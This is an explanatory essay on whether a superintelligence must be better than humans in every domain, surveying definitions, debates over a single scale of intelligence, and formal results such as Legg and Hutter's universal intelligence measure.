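# Must a superintelligence be better than humans at everything, or only in some domains?

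## The claim that a superintelligence would be better at everything

A superintelligence is a mind whose cognitive performance greatly exceeds that of humans. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1960s, nearly always in relation to machines, and members of the US Congress have now proposed a law against building one. Most writers on the subject describe a superintelligence as better than humans at practically everything. The opposing view is that a machine could be far better than humans at mathematics, science and games without being better at everything people do, just as a great mathematician may be a mediocre parent or a poor negotiator.

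Suppose a computer system proves theorems that mathematicians have failed to prove for a century, but runs a class of three-year-olds only about as well as a good nursery teacher. Two people who agree on every fact about this system can still disagree on whether it is a superintelligence, because they may define the term differently or compare the system with different people.

### What the definitions require

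In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition covers every intellectual activity. If managing a room of small children counts as one, a theorem-proving machine that is only as good at it as a good teacher doesn't qualify, because it would have to be far better than the best teacher.

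Good's best-known conclusion requires much less than his definition does. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. This argument requires the machine to be better than people only at designing machines, so it would still hold if the machine were very bad at something else, such as looking after toddlers.

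Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counts social skills among these fields, along with wisdom and creativity in science. "Practically" allows an exception or two, but not for social skills as a whole, since the definition names them. A system that outclassed the best diplomats and therapists might still qualify if it only equalled a good nursery teacher, whose work draws heavily on social skill, but not if it was ordinary with people in general. Bostrom applied the requirement strictly enough to exclude companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

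Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied the wording that most later writers use. It defines a superintelligence as a mind which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Erler and Müller 2025, *AI as IA*). A domain here is a group of related tasks, such as chess, number theory or raising a child. Bostrom called the definition tentative. "Virtually" permits exceptions without fixing their number. "Of interest" makes the list of domains depend on whose interests count, since a parent would include the care of small children and a military planner might not. The 2014 wording also replaces the "best human brains" of 1998 with "humans", which could mean the cleverest people alive or ordinary ones. Erler and Müller point out that Bostrom has a separate category for "domain-specific" superintelligences. Their examples are Deep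 Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, a Google program that plays chess, Go and shogi. So one can call the theorem prover a mathematical superintelligence and leave open whether it is a superintelligence in the general sense.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) gives the strictest version in *Superintelligent*. He drops "virtually" and requires superiority by a significant margin over all humans in every cognitive domain. He makes an exception for tasks that have a best possible performance, where reaching it is enough. In noughts and crosses, his example, perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so no mind can beat a careful human. This exception would cover the nursery system only if a good teacher already did as well as any mind could, which is hard to believe. Yudkowsky adds that no human or group of humans should be able to spot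 a predictable error in a superintelligence's estimates, or think of a plan that serves its goals better than its own. If the machine's goal is to calm a frightened child and a teacher can reliably name a better way, the machine does not meet this definition.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar set a much lower bar in the bill they introduced in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A system therefore need only equal humans, and it may fall short of them in many domains. Our nursery system would probably qualify if its abilities extended well beyond mathematics and childcare. The bill also covers any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities.

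### Artificial general intelligence and "jagged" ability

The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is similarly loose. It means AI that roughly matches humans over a wide range of cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and could take over wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 for a book that described AGI by its ability to solve varied problems and learn new ones, without reference to human ability.

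Definitions of AGI have since multiplied. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner has collected several, including two from OpenAI: systems "generally smarter than humans", and systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind's definition requires AI to match humans at most cognitive tasks, while its head, Demis Hassabis, requires all the cognitive capabilities humans have. A machine that could not manage a nursery class might therefore meet the company's definition but not his. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether humans are general, and so doubt that AGI makes sense as a target. They would rather see AI specialise.

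In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current systems already exceed humans in many respects but lack breadth. They therefore reject the idea that AGI, the stage before superintelligence, would be merely level with humans at every task.

The usual word for such a profile is "jagged". O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, finds "jagged intelligence" in a 2024 message by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and an earlier "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 paper that the management scholar Ethan Mollick co-wrote. The paper's point was that AI does some tasks easily and fails at others that look about equally hard. In April 2025 Mollick suggested that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were a "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how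 people work, but unreliable enough that people still had to find out where they failed. Metz (2026), in the newspaper article *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, reports that researchers describe AI as far better than humans at some tasks and far worse at others.

The word "jagged" covers unevenness on two scales. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides cognition into ten domains and finds that scores vary widely between them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) concerns unevenness on a smaller scale, where a system answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. The gaps between domains matter most for the dispute about superintelligence, though the smaller-scale unevenness makes it harder to say that a machine has mastered a domain at all.

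### Three claims and an example

"Better than humans" can mean at least three things. Uniform superiority means at least matching the human standard in every domain on a stated list and exceeding it in some. A higher average means that the system's average score across the domains is above the human average. Superiority in chosen domains means that the system is better in the domains someone has chosen as important, though it may be worse in the others.

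Take five domains and let the best human in each score 100. The figures for the two machines are invented.

| Domain | Best human | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 100 | 300 | 105 |
| Chess | 100 | 250 | 105 |
| Predicting protein structures | 100 | 200 | 105 |
| Negotiation | 100 | 90 | 105 |
| Teaching a nursery class | 100 | 60 | 105 |
| Average | 100 | 180 | 105 |

System A has by far the higher average but loses to the best human in two domains, while System B loses in none. If a superintelligence must be better at everything, only B could qualify, and its case is rather weak because Good and Bostrom both require a large margin and B's is five per cent. If a superintelligence is judged by its average, A is the obvious candidate. Anyone who cares mainly about science will also prefer A.

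The average depends on how much each domain counts. The ranking here is fairly robust, because A stays ahead of B until nursery teaching makes up 70 per cent of the total weight, with the other four domains sharing the rest equally. A more serious problem is that averaging requires a common unit, and nobody knows how much skill at chess equals a given amount of skill with three-year-olds. Uniform superiority avoids both problems because it only requires being able to tell who did better within each domain.

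It has its own weakness, because the verdict depends on how we divide up the domains. If we merge number theory with nursery teaching as "scholarship and teaching", A averages 180 there. If we merge chess with negotiation as "strategy", A averages 170. Since A scores 200 on protein structures, it now beats the best human scores in all three domains on the list, and the averages hide its failures. A finer division can have the opposite effect. If we split nursery teaching into storytelling, settling quarrels and noticing that a child is ill, B might lose at one of them. A claim to be better at everything therefore means little without a list of the domains.

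### Better than whom

The table compares the machine with the best human expert in each field, although no single person scores 100 in all five rows. That comparison is still the natural reading of Good's "any man however clever", since a different clever person can be chosen for each activity.

The nursery case has the opposite result when the machine is compared with the average adult. Most adults have never run a nursery class and would do it badly, so a machine that equals a good teacher is already well ahead of them. Burnell and colleagues propose a similar standard. They would give the same tasks to a machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then record what share of the people the machine beats in each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A machine above the median in all ten would match at least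 half the sample in each. Their most demanding profile puts the machine at the 99th percentile in every faculty, but they warn that even this would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. In a country of 50 million adults, about half a million people could still be better than such a machine at any given faculty.

Even the average human is an imprecise standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools that "human level" has no fixed reference point. Using a representative sample partly answers this objection because it specifies which humans are meant, but a different sample would give a different standard.

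Humanity working together is a much harder standard to beat. Bostrom's 2014 book, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), distinguishes matching an individual human from matching the combined intellect of humanity, and reserves "strong superintelligence" for what lies far beyond both. Genewein and colleagues quantify a similar standard. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do it in perhaps a tenth of the time, across virtually all domains of human activity. If cooperation raised the human score to 150 in every row of the table, System B would lose all five and System A would keep its three wins. In practice, cooperation would help more in some domains than in others. Ten thousand mathematicians can achieve much more than one, but ten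 thousand nursery teachers would probably not run a class much better than one good teacher.

A superintelligence is hardest to compare with people who use AI tools, because those people improve whenever the AI does. If people can give their number theory, chess and protein structures to System A and do the negotiating and teaching themselves, the partnership scores 300, 250, 200, 100 and 100 on those tasks, and System A alone doesn't beat it at any of them. Genewein and colleagues observe that, in the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and setting it to work. They rule this out by allowing their hypothetical experts only the technology of 2010.

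Genewein and colleagues also consider turning the problem into a test, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. If the partnership gives each task to whichever partner is better at it, human help raises A's average from 180 to 190 and leaves B's at 105, so B passes the test and A fails despite its much higher average. They keep their other definition, partly because the test suggests that people would be superfluous, even though such a system would still need people to direct it towards results they found worthwhile.

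### Three questions to keep apart

Whether a superintelligence must be better than humans at everything depends on how the word is defined. Yudkowsky's definition requires it, except for tasks where improving on human performance is impossible. Bostrom's definition comes close to requiring it, and the Sanders and Casar bill does not require it. No experiment could show which definition is right, but one can be more useful than another for a given purpose. A law meant to prevent a catastrophe has good reason to define the term more broadly than a philosopher would.

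Whether a mind could be better than humans at everything is a separate question from how superintelligence is defined. The answer depends on whether skill in one domain has to come at the expense of skill in another, and on how much better than the best human it is possible to be in each.

Even if a mind better than humans at everything is possible, the AI that companies are building now might never become one. Whether it will can be judged only from evidence of how these systems perform in tests and in paid work, and how quickly they improve in the domains where they are weak.

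Arguments go wrong when they treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. Suppose someone defines a superintelligence as better than humans at everything, calls a machine a superintelligence because it is far ahead of every mathematician, and concludes that it must also be a master of persuasion. That conclusion rests on the definition, not on any test of the machine's persuasion. The reverse mistake is to infer from one machine's failure with a nursery class that no machine could ever be better than people at everything. Genewein and colleagues avoid both errors by reserving the word for systems that are superhuman across virtually all domains, while accepting that progress towards such systems may be jagged. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and expect people to keep outperforming AI in some respects for as long as the two differ in architecture. They think a mind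 that beats us at virtually everything is much less likely than something like the philosopher Susan Schneider's "savant systems", which are superhuman in some domains and well below human level in others.

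## Whether minds can be ranked on one scale of intelligence

Anyone who calls a machine smarter than people, without naming a task, assumes that minds can be ranked on one scale. If such a scale exists, a superintelligence would rank very high on it, and we could expect it to beat us at most things, much as a stronger person finds most objects easier to lift. Many philosophers and AI researchers deny that the scale exists. If they are right, the implications are less clear, because a machine could still be better than people in every domain.

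### Many dimensions

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues against a single scale of intelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website The Technium. He thinks intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning, emotional intelligence and long-term memory, and that a mind can have a lot of one and little of another. People tend to picture it like loudness instead, he writes, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius at the loud end and plenty of room above. Zoologists have no measurement that would rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. Search engines already have far better memories than we do, but we don't call them superhuman, because we are better at so much else. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

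The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He says intelligence may well have many dimensions, but so does playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is still vastly better at it than Felten, because each beats him at all three skills. That ranking holds however the skills are weighted.

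Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order, because it orders some pairs and leaves others unranked. In the earlier table, System A has mixed results, so it can't be ranked above or below the best human. System B outranks the best human whatever weight each domain gets, so a system that is better at everything can be ranked above humans without a common scale.

Kelly also assumes that being better at everything is a meaningful notion when he predicts that no single machine will do everything we do better than we do it. He argues that designers cannot optimise every dimension at once, so a machine built to do everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He points out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person can physically do.

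The trade-off is plausible, but it is between specialist and general machines. If a specialist system scores 300 in some domain and a general one scores 150, the general one still beats a human who scores 100. Kelly's argument requires that breadth weaken a general machine so much that it falls below human level in some domain, and the record of physical machines is rather thin evidence for that. He admits that he could be wrong, and that someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence.

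Felten's analogy has a weakness too, which a reader pointed out in a comment on his post. We know which skills a centre fielder needs and can measure them, but there is no agreed list of the skills that make up intelligence.

### Why there is no correct weighting

Chilson and Schwitzgebel base their argument on the lack of such a list. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. General intelligence is then a matter of degree, since even a very simple system achieves some goals in some environments, and no finite mind could achieve every goal in every environment.

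To turn this capacity into a single number, we would have to list the types of goal and environment, score the mind on each, and decide how much each should count. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no correct way to draw up the list or set the weights. They write that one model might give a mind an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible model would give a very different figure. They infer that general intelligence, as a single quantity, is something we have constructed and could have constructed differently. They add that if different abilities are only weakly correlated, as they believe, a single number would lose much of the information.

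People look much less general when we consider more environments. We would fail at almost all our plans in the deep sea or in interstellar space, just as a server running a language model would fail in a desert without a power supply. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it unfair to judge either mind by such places. Their desert example also shows that requiring a superintelligence to be better in every environment is too strict, since a person there could at least walk away. A sensible claim of uniform superiority must cover fewer environments, which is presumably why Bostrom wrote "domains of interest".

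The argument rules out a precise, universal score, but many comparisons are still possible. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. When nearly every reasonable weighting produces the same ranking, the lack of a single correct weighting hardly matters.

They also argue that if abilities need not go together, neither a high IQ test score nor one absurd mistake shows how intelligent an AI system is in general. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, as do people, who fall for optical illusions.

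Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call the opposing views realism and pluralism. Realists hold that intelligence is one capacity, which different minds have to different degrees. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each tied to the setting in which it developed, and the strictest pluralists reject any comparison between different kinds of system. Oldenburg and colleagues point out a problem with strict pluralism. If every successful way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this problem by applying one definition to all minds and allowing that some meet it more broadly than others. Realists need not rank all minds in a single order, since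 they can accept that different systems do best under different limits of time and memory.

### Whether people must keep some advantages

Chilson and Schwitzgebel take their alternative to superintelligence from Susan Schneider. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) uses "hyperintelligent" for a class of systems that includes both savants and superintelligences. Her examples of savants are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Gemini, which were far ahead of people in some ways but struggled with things most adults find easy, such as counting. To make one of them match a normal adult, engineers would have to make it worse at what it did best. Schneider therefore warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent could be caught off guard. Chatbots' weaknesses have changed since Llama 2 came out in 2023, but her warning does not depend on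 which weaknesses a system has.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that humans will keep some advantages over AI because the two have different architectures, and they have good evidence that the difference matters. A change to an image that is too small for people to see can make an image classifier mislabel it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose 2019 work they cite, found that the classifiers were responding consistently to image features that people cannot see. If such a system reaches its answers differently from us, we should expect it to fail on different cases.

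A machine could fail in different places than people do and still fail less often than they do in every domain. Chess programs work very differently from grandmasters and still beat them. People keep an advantage only if the best machine stays below human level in at least one domain. Neither the difference in architecture nor the lack of a correct way to weight different abilities guarantees that such a domain exists.

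The chance that a machine beats people in every domain depends on numbers we can't get from a definition of intelligence. Suppose there are 50 domains, and a machine has a 90 per cent chance of beating people in each, independently of the others. Its chance of winning all 50 is about half a per cent. If its chance in each domain is 99 per cent, its chance of winning all 50 is about 60 per cent. Both chances of winning all 50 would be higher if success in one domain made success in the others more likely. So the prediction that a machine won't beat people in every domain could be reasonable for machines that are slightly better than people in most domains and wrong for machines that are much better.

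As separate evidence, Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention limits in AI's data and training, and its trouble with everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity. These problems are good reasons to expect gaps for some time, but engineers can work on all of them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, rejects the idea of general intelligence at least as firmly as Chilson and Schwitzgebel do. Yet *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) reports that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans "in all domains". One can therefore reject the single scale and still expect people to lose every advantage they have over machines.

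### Superintelligence and superpowers

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a different complaint, that "superintelligence" lumps together abilities with nothing in common. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that Aaronson published, Pinker compares the word with "superpower". Anyone can define a superpower as flight, X-ray vision, enormous strength and so on, and would recognise Superman on meeting him. But he argues that no single kind of body produces all these abilities, and that athletes cannot get them by taking more steroids. We do have machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, but each relies on its own technology, and the idea of superpowers would not help us understand them.

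Pinker accepts the general factor as a measure of differences between people, but considers it irrelevant to AI. He says that if superintelligence meant very high scores on IQ-test tasks, we would have had it since the 1970s, because a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person.

Pinker called superintelligence incoherent, and Aaronson answers that a concept is coherent if we could recognise an example of it. A perpetual motion machine is coherent in this sense, even though it is physically impossible. So the question is whether a superintelligence is physically possible. Aaronson asks us to imagine a mind that exceeds the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a shortage of energy all limited the human brain, and evolution did not shape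 it for algebraic number theory. He sees no reason to think the brain is anywhere near the limit of what is physically possible. This also answers Kelly, who asks why humans could not already be at the maximum.

Aaronson answers the charge of lumping things together by comparing it to an objection that would have sounded reasonable in the 19th century but would have been wrong. An imaginary sceptic who heard about the computer could have asked why anyone would want one device to play music, keep a calendar, order food and do difficult calculations.

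The computer could combine these tasks because they are all ways of processing information. Superman's powers, such as flight and X-ray vision, have no such common basis. Proving theorems and calming a frightened child might resemble either the computer's tasks or Superman's powers, and each man chose an analogy that assumes his own answer. But a computer does not need a single underlying ability to do many tasks, because it can run a separate program for each. Even if Pinker is right that intelligence consists of many unrelated mechanisms, one machine could contain them all.

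Pinker's practical doubts are harder to dismiss. He argues that surpassing humans at everything would mean solving a great many hard problems, and that it is unclear why anyone would pay to duplicate a whole human being. Nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, predicted in the 1960s, never arrived because they would have been very hard to make and not much use. Pinker thought AI was years if not decades from mastering driving, for example. Aaronson thought much of this was a question of timescale, and driving supports his view, since Waymo now runs a commercial driverless taxi service in several American cities. But companies had an enormous incentive to solve driving. In a domain where nobody would pay for a superhuman machine, people might stay ahead because nobody tries to build one.

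### Intelligence as a useful shorthand

The writer Scott Alexander defends the ordinary use of the word "intelligence" in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that concepts are "bundles of useful correlations" and that intelligence is no worse a concept than strength. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, meaning that he would beat her at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and many other things. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might box better and the other lift more. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but we can't necessarily say whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

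The shorthand works as long as the abilities tend to go together. Alexander notes that verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, correlate at 0.72, close to the 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. If arm strength were unrelated to grip strength or to winning fights, he says, we should give up the word "strength".

Alexander then extends the argument to AI. The computer scientist Richard Sutton used the name "bitter lesson" for the finding that more computing power and training data improve AI more than clever attempts to program human understanding into it. Alexander says that a bigger network with more data and a better design performs better on a very wide range of tasks, which is why GPT-4 outclassed GPT-2. If a few causes raise many abilities together, it makes sense to have one word for the general level of those abilities.

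This is a good defence of the word, and it requires much less than a precise scale. Alexander does not think it implies uniform superiority either. He expects a large enough network to be smarter than humans in many ways, but when he asks whether that means every way, he answers "Maybe not".

Abilities can rise together and remain very uneven. Suppose each new version of System A scores 10 per cent more than the last in every domain. After one step it is still behind the best human in negotiation, at 99, and well behind in nursery teaching, at 66. After six steps it is ahead in all five domains, but its profile is as uneven as before. If the human standard doesn't change and no domain has a ceiling near it, general progress will eventually make a system better than humans in every domain. Alexander's correlations are some reason to expect this, but they don't show whether nursery teaching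 would improve at the same rate as chess.

*Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the extension to AI. It argues that AI models combine several distinct functions, so we should break up the concept of intelligence when discussing them. Alexander could accept that the functions are distinct and still argue that computing power and data improve them all. Oldenburg and colleagues observe that when larger models do better on many tests, realists see progress towards a general capacity, while pluralists see better performance on those particular tests. Testing models on tasks that nobody had in mind when training them could provide more evidence.

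### Whether humans are general

The dispute also depends on whether human intelligence is itself narrow. In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks we only seem general to ourselves. His example is chess, which people play badly compared with computers because we lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

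Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis uses general intelligence to mean the ability to learn any computable task, given enough time, memory and data. He bases this on the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation another computer can. He argues that brains and large AI models are both general because they are approximate Turing machines. He was also impressed that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747.

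*AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, as the "no free lunch" theorem implies. But it emphasises that the brain could learn almost anything, especially since people can build tools to help them.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, reply that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, it has finite memory, time and attention, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Kelly made a similar point in 2017, stressing that all computers are equivalent only if they have infinite memory and time. The writer Venkatesh Rao also rejects the step from computation to intelligence, and adds in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* that he doesn't regard humans as general intelligences either.

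This reply seems right. With unlimited memory and time, a home computer from the 1980s could run any program that a modern data centre can. If that were enough for general intelligence, the home computer would have it too, and the term wouldn't help us compare minds.

Turing's result matters for the claim that people will always keep some advantage. If human thinking is a kind of computation, then machines could in principle match any human skill, and a lasting human advantage would have to come from something like speed, cost or a lack of data. Kelly believes speed is decisive, because he thinks only tissue like ours could run a humanlike mind at a useful pace. But a machine would outdo a teacher if it got better results, even without a humanlike mind.

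Disagreement about the word "general" is partly about which tasks to count. Goldfeder and colleagues say that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. They find it circular to define generality by what humans can do and then use humans as the model of it. Daily Nous's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises the case that AGI has already arrived, which takes the opposite approach. On that view, humans are the clearest example of general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it however well it calculates.

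This disagreement matters less for superintelligence than its intensity suggests, because a superintelligence has to beat humans at what humans do, whether or not we call that range general. LeCun and Hassabis both expect machines to cover that range eventually, though LeCun expects it to happen slowly. Park (2026), in the Korean news report *Yann LeCun: "AI Domination of Humanity Is Science Fiction"*, quotes him as saying in Seoul that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman AI will suddenly appear. Felten similarly expected machines to pass us in one dimension after another, with no single moment of overtaking.

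### Learning a skill and already having it

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. They define it as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They mainly distinguish a system that can already do a task from one that can learn to do it. A machine that had never encountered a nursery class could be an SAI, provided it could learn to run one better than the best teacher. Under Bostrom's definition, which concerns performance, its inability to run the class would count against it until it had learned.

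One proposal is to measure SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills, because any checklist of skills would never stop growing. Current AI may be weaker by this standard than its results in mathematics and programming suggest. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, says in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* that models are strong in both subjects but still cannot learn from experience.

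Goldfeder and colleagues use SAI to argue for specialisation. When a network trains on unrelated tasks, the tasks can compete for its capacity and make it worse at each, an effect called negative transfer. They cite AlphaFold, which succeeded at predicting protein structures because it was designed and trained for that one problem, and they doubt that a system that also folded laundry would do as well. Their definition is still very demanding, because an SAI must be able to become better than humans at any human task, even if it isn't already better at all of them.

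A system that can master any task may not be able to master all of them at once. It might reach a superhuman level in any of the table's five domains but lose much of that skill when it learns the next. Such a system could be an SAI without ever being ahead of humans in all five at the same time. People face a similar limit, since nobody has time to become both a leading number theorist and a leading diplomat. But engineers can copy software, so five copies of the system, each trained for a different domain, would together be ahead in all five domains.

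Goldfeder and colleagues suggest combining specialists into larger systems where necessary, and note that some models already send each query to a specialised part of the network. Bostrom refused to count companies as superintelligences because they are not intellects. One could say the same of five programs behind a single screen, though a diplomat negotiating with the system would have little reason to care whether it was one intellect or several programs.

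Ranking minds by how fast they learn still requires deciding how much weight to give each subject. If one system learns number theory in a day and nursery teaching in a year, and another takes a month to learn each, which one learns faster overall depends on those weights. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the tasks beyond human ability to those with "utility", and leave others to decide what "utility" means.

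## What mathematics says about being better at everything

Whether one mind can be better than another at everything is a mathematical question once "everything" is defined. Researchers have often taken it to include every problem a computer could pose, and have proved that no mind can be better than another at all of them. Their proofs rely on problems that nobody would ever meet, so they don't show whether a machine could be better than people at everything people do.

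### One score for all environments

Shane Legg, who helped to coin the term AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would cover people, dogs, flies and computer programs alike. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it with a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

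An agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, such as chess or a maze, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while no short program can print a typical random string of the same length. The environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with each extra bit of complexity. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum (Σ) of its weighted rewards over all the environments a computer could simulate.

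Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of one, two and three bits. The rewards are invented.

| Environment | Weight | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1 bit) | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second (2 bits) | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Third (3 bits) | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | 0.675 | 0.5625 |

Agent X has the higher total even though Agent Y does far better in the third environment. So, as with System A's higher average earlier, a higher score on this measure doesn't imply that an agent is better in every environment.

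Legg and Hutter give an example in which a fool beats an intelligent player. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, and the player gets the note only by answering "yes". An intelligent player soon answers "yes" every time, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who does so in the 13th round. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say "no" then and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows, which won't always succeed. Even AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, would do worse than a fool in some environments.

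The score also depends heavily on the weights. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and the machine could do nothing else. A crude program that only records which actions have earned rewards would score higher. If describing a nursery class takes 1,000 bits more than describing noughts and crosses, which is surely an underestimate, the class's weight is smaller by a factor of 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. A machine could therefore do very badly in that environment and lose almost nothing from its total.

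Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, although a complicated formula that fits the same four numbers gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force here. Preferring simple explanations is a sensible way to learn about the world, but it doesn't justify giving less weight to complicated tasks, and most of what people value is complicated.

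Nobody can calculate the exact score of a person or a machine, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) accept in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score, and wondered whether we would do much better than some machine-learning algorithms.

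### Why no agent wins in every environment

We could compare agents in each environment separately instead of adding up their rewards. An agent is "Pareto optimal" if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* treats Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for any optimal agent and proves that AIXI meets it.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy, meaning an agent's complete rule for acting, is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. This includes the policies of an agent that acts at random and one that never does anything, so Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish better agents from worse ones.

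A short proof shows that even a brilliant machine cannot be uniformly superior to a dull one that always presses the left button. If the two ever behave differently, there must be a first time, say the fifth move, when the brilliant machine presses a different button. We can then design an environment that gives both machines the same experiences for four moves and makes all later rewards depend on the fifth. Pressing left on that move earns the maximum reward forever after, and pressing anything else earns nothing forever after. The dull machine does better in this environment.

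Leike and Hutter call such cases "buddy environments" because each one favors a particular policy over its rivals. A computer can easily simulate them, since the program needs to store only a short history and one approved action. The problem therefore remains even if "everything" includes only fairly simple environments.

It follows that no machine could be better than people in every computable environment. But the same proof shows that people aren't better than the left-pressing machine in every one either. Because the result applies equally to such a simple machine, it gives us no reason to think we have a lasting advantage at anything we care about. The buddy environment for a nursery teacher might be a class where every child is miserable for ever unless the teacher's first word on the first morning is "hello". No teacher will ever face such a class, so a machine that would fail there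 could still be better with real children than any teacher.

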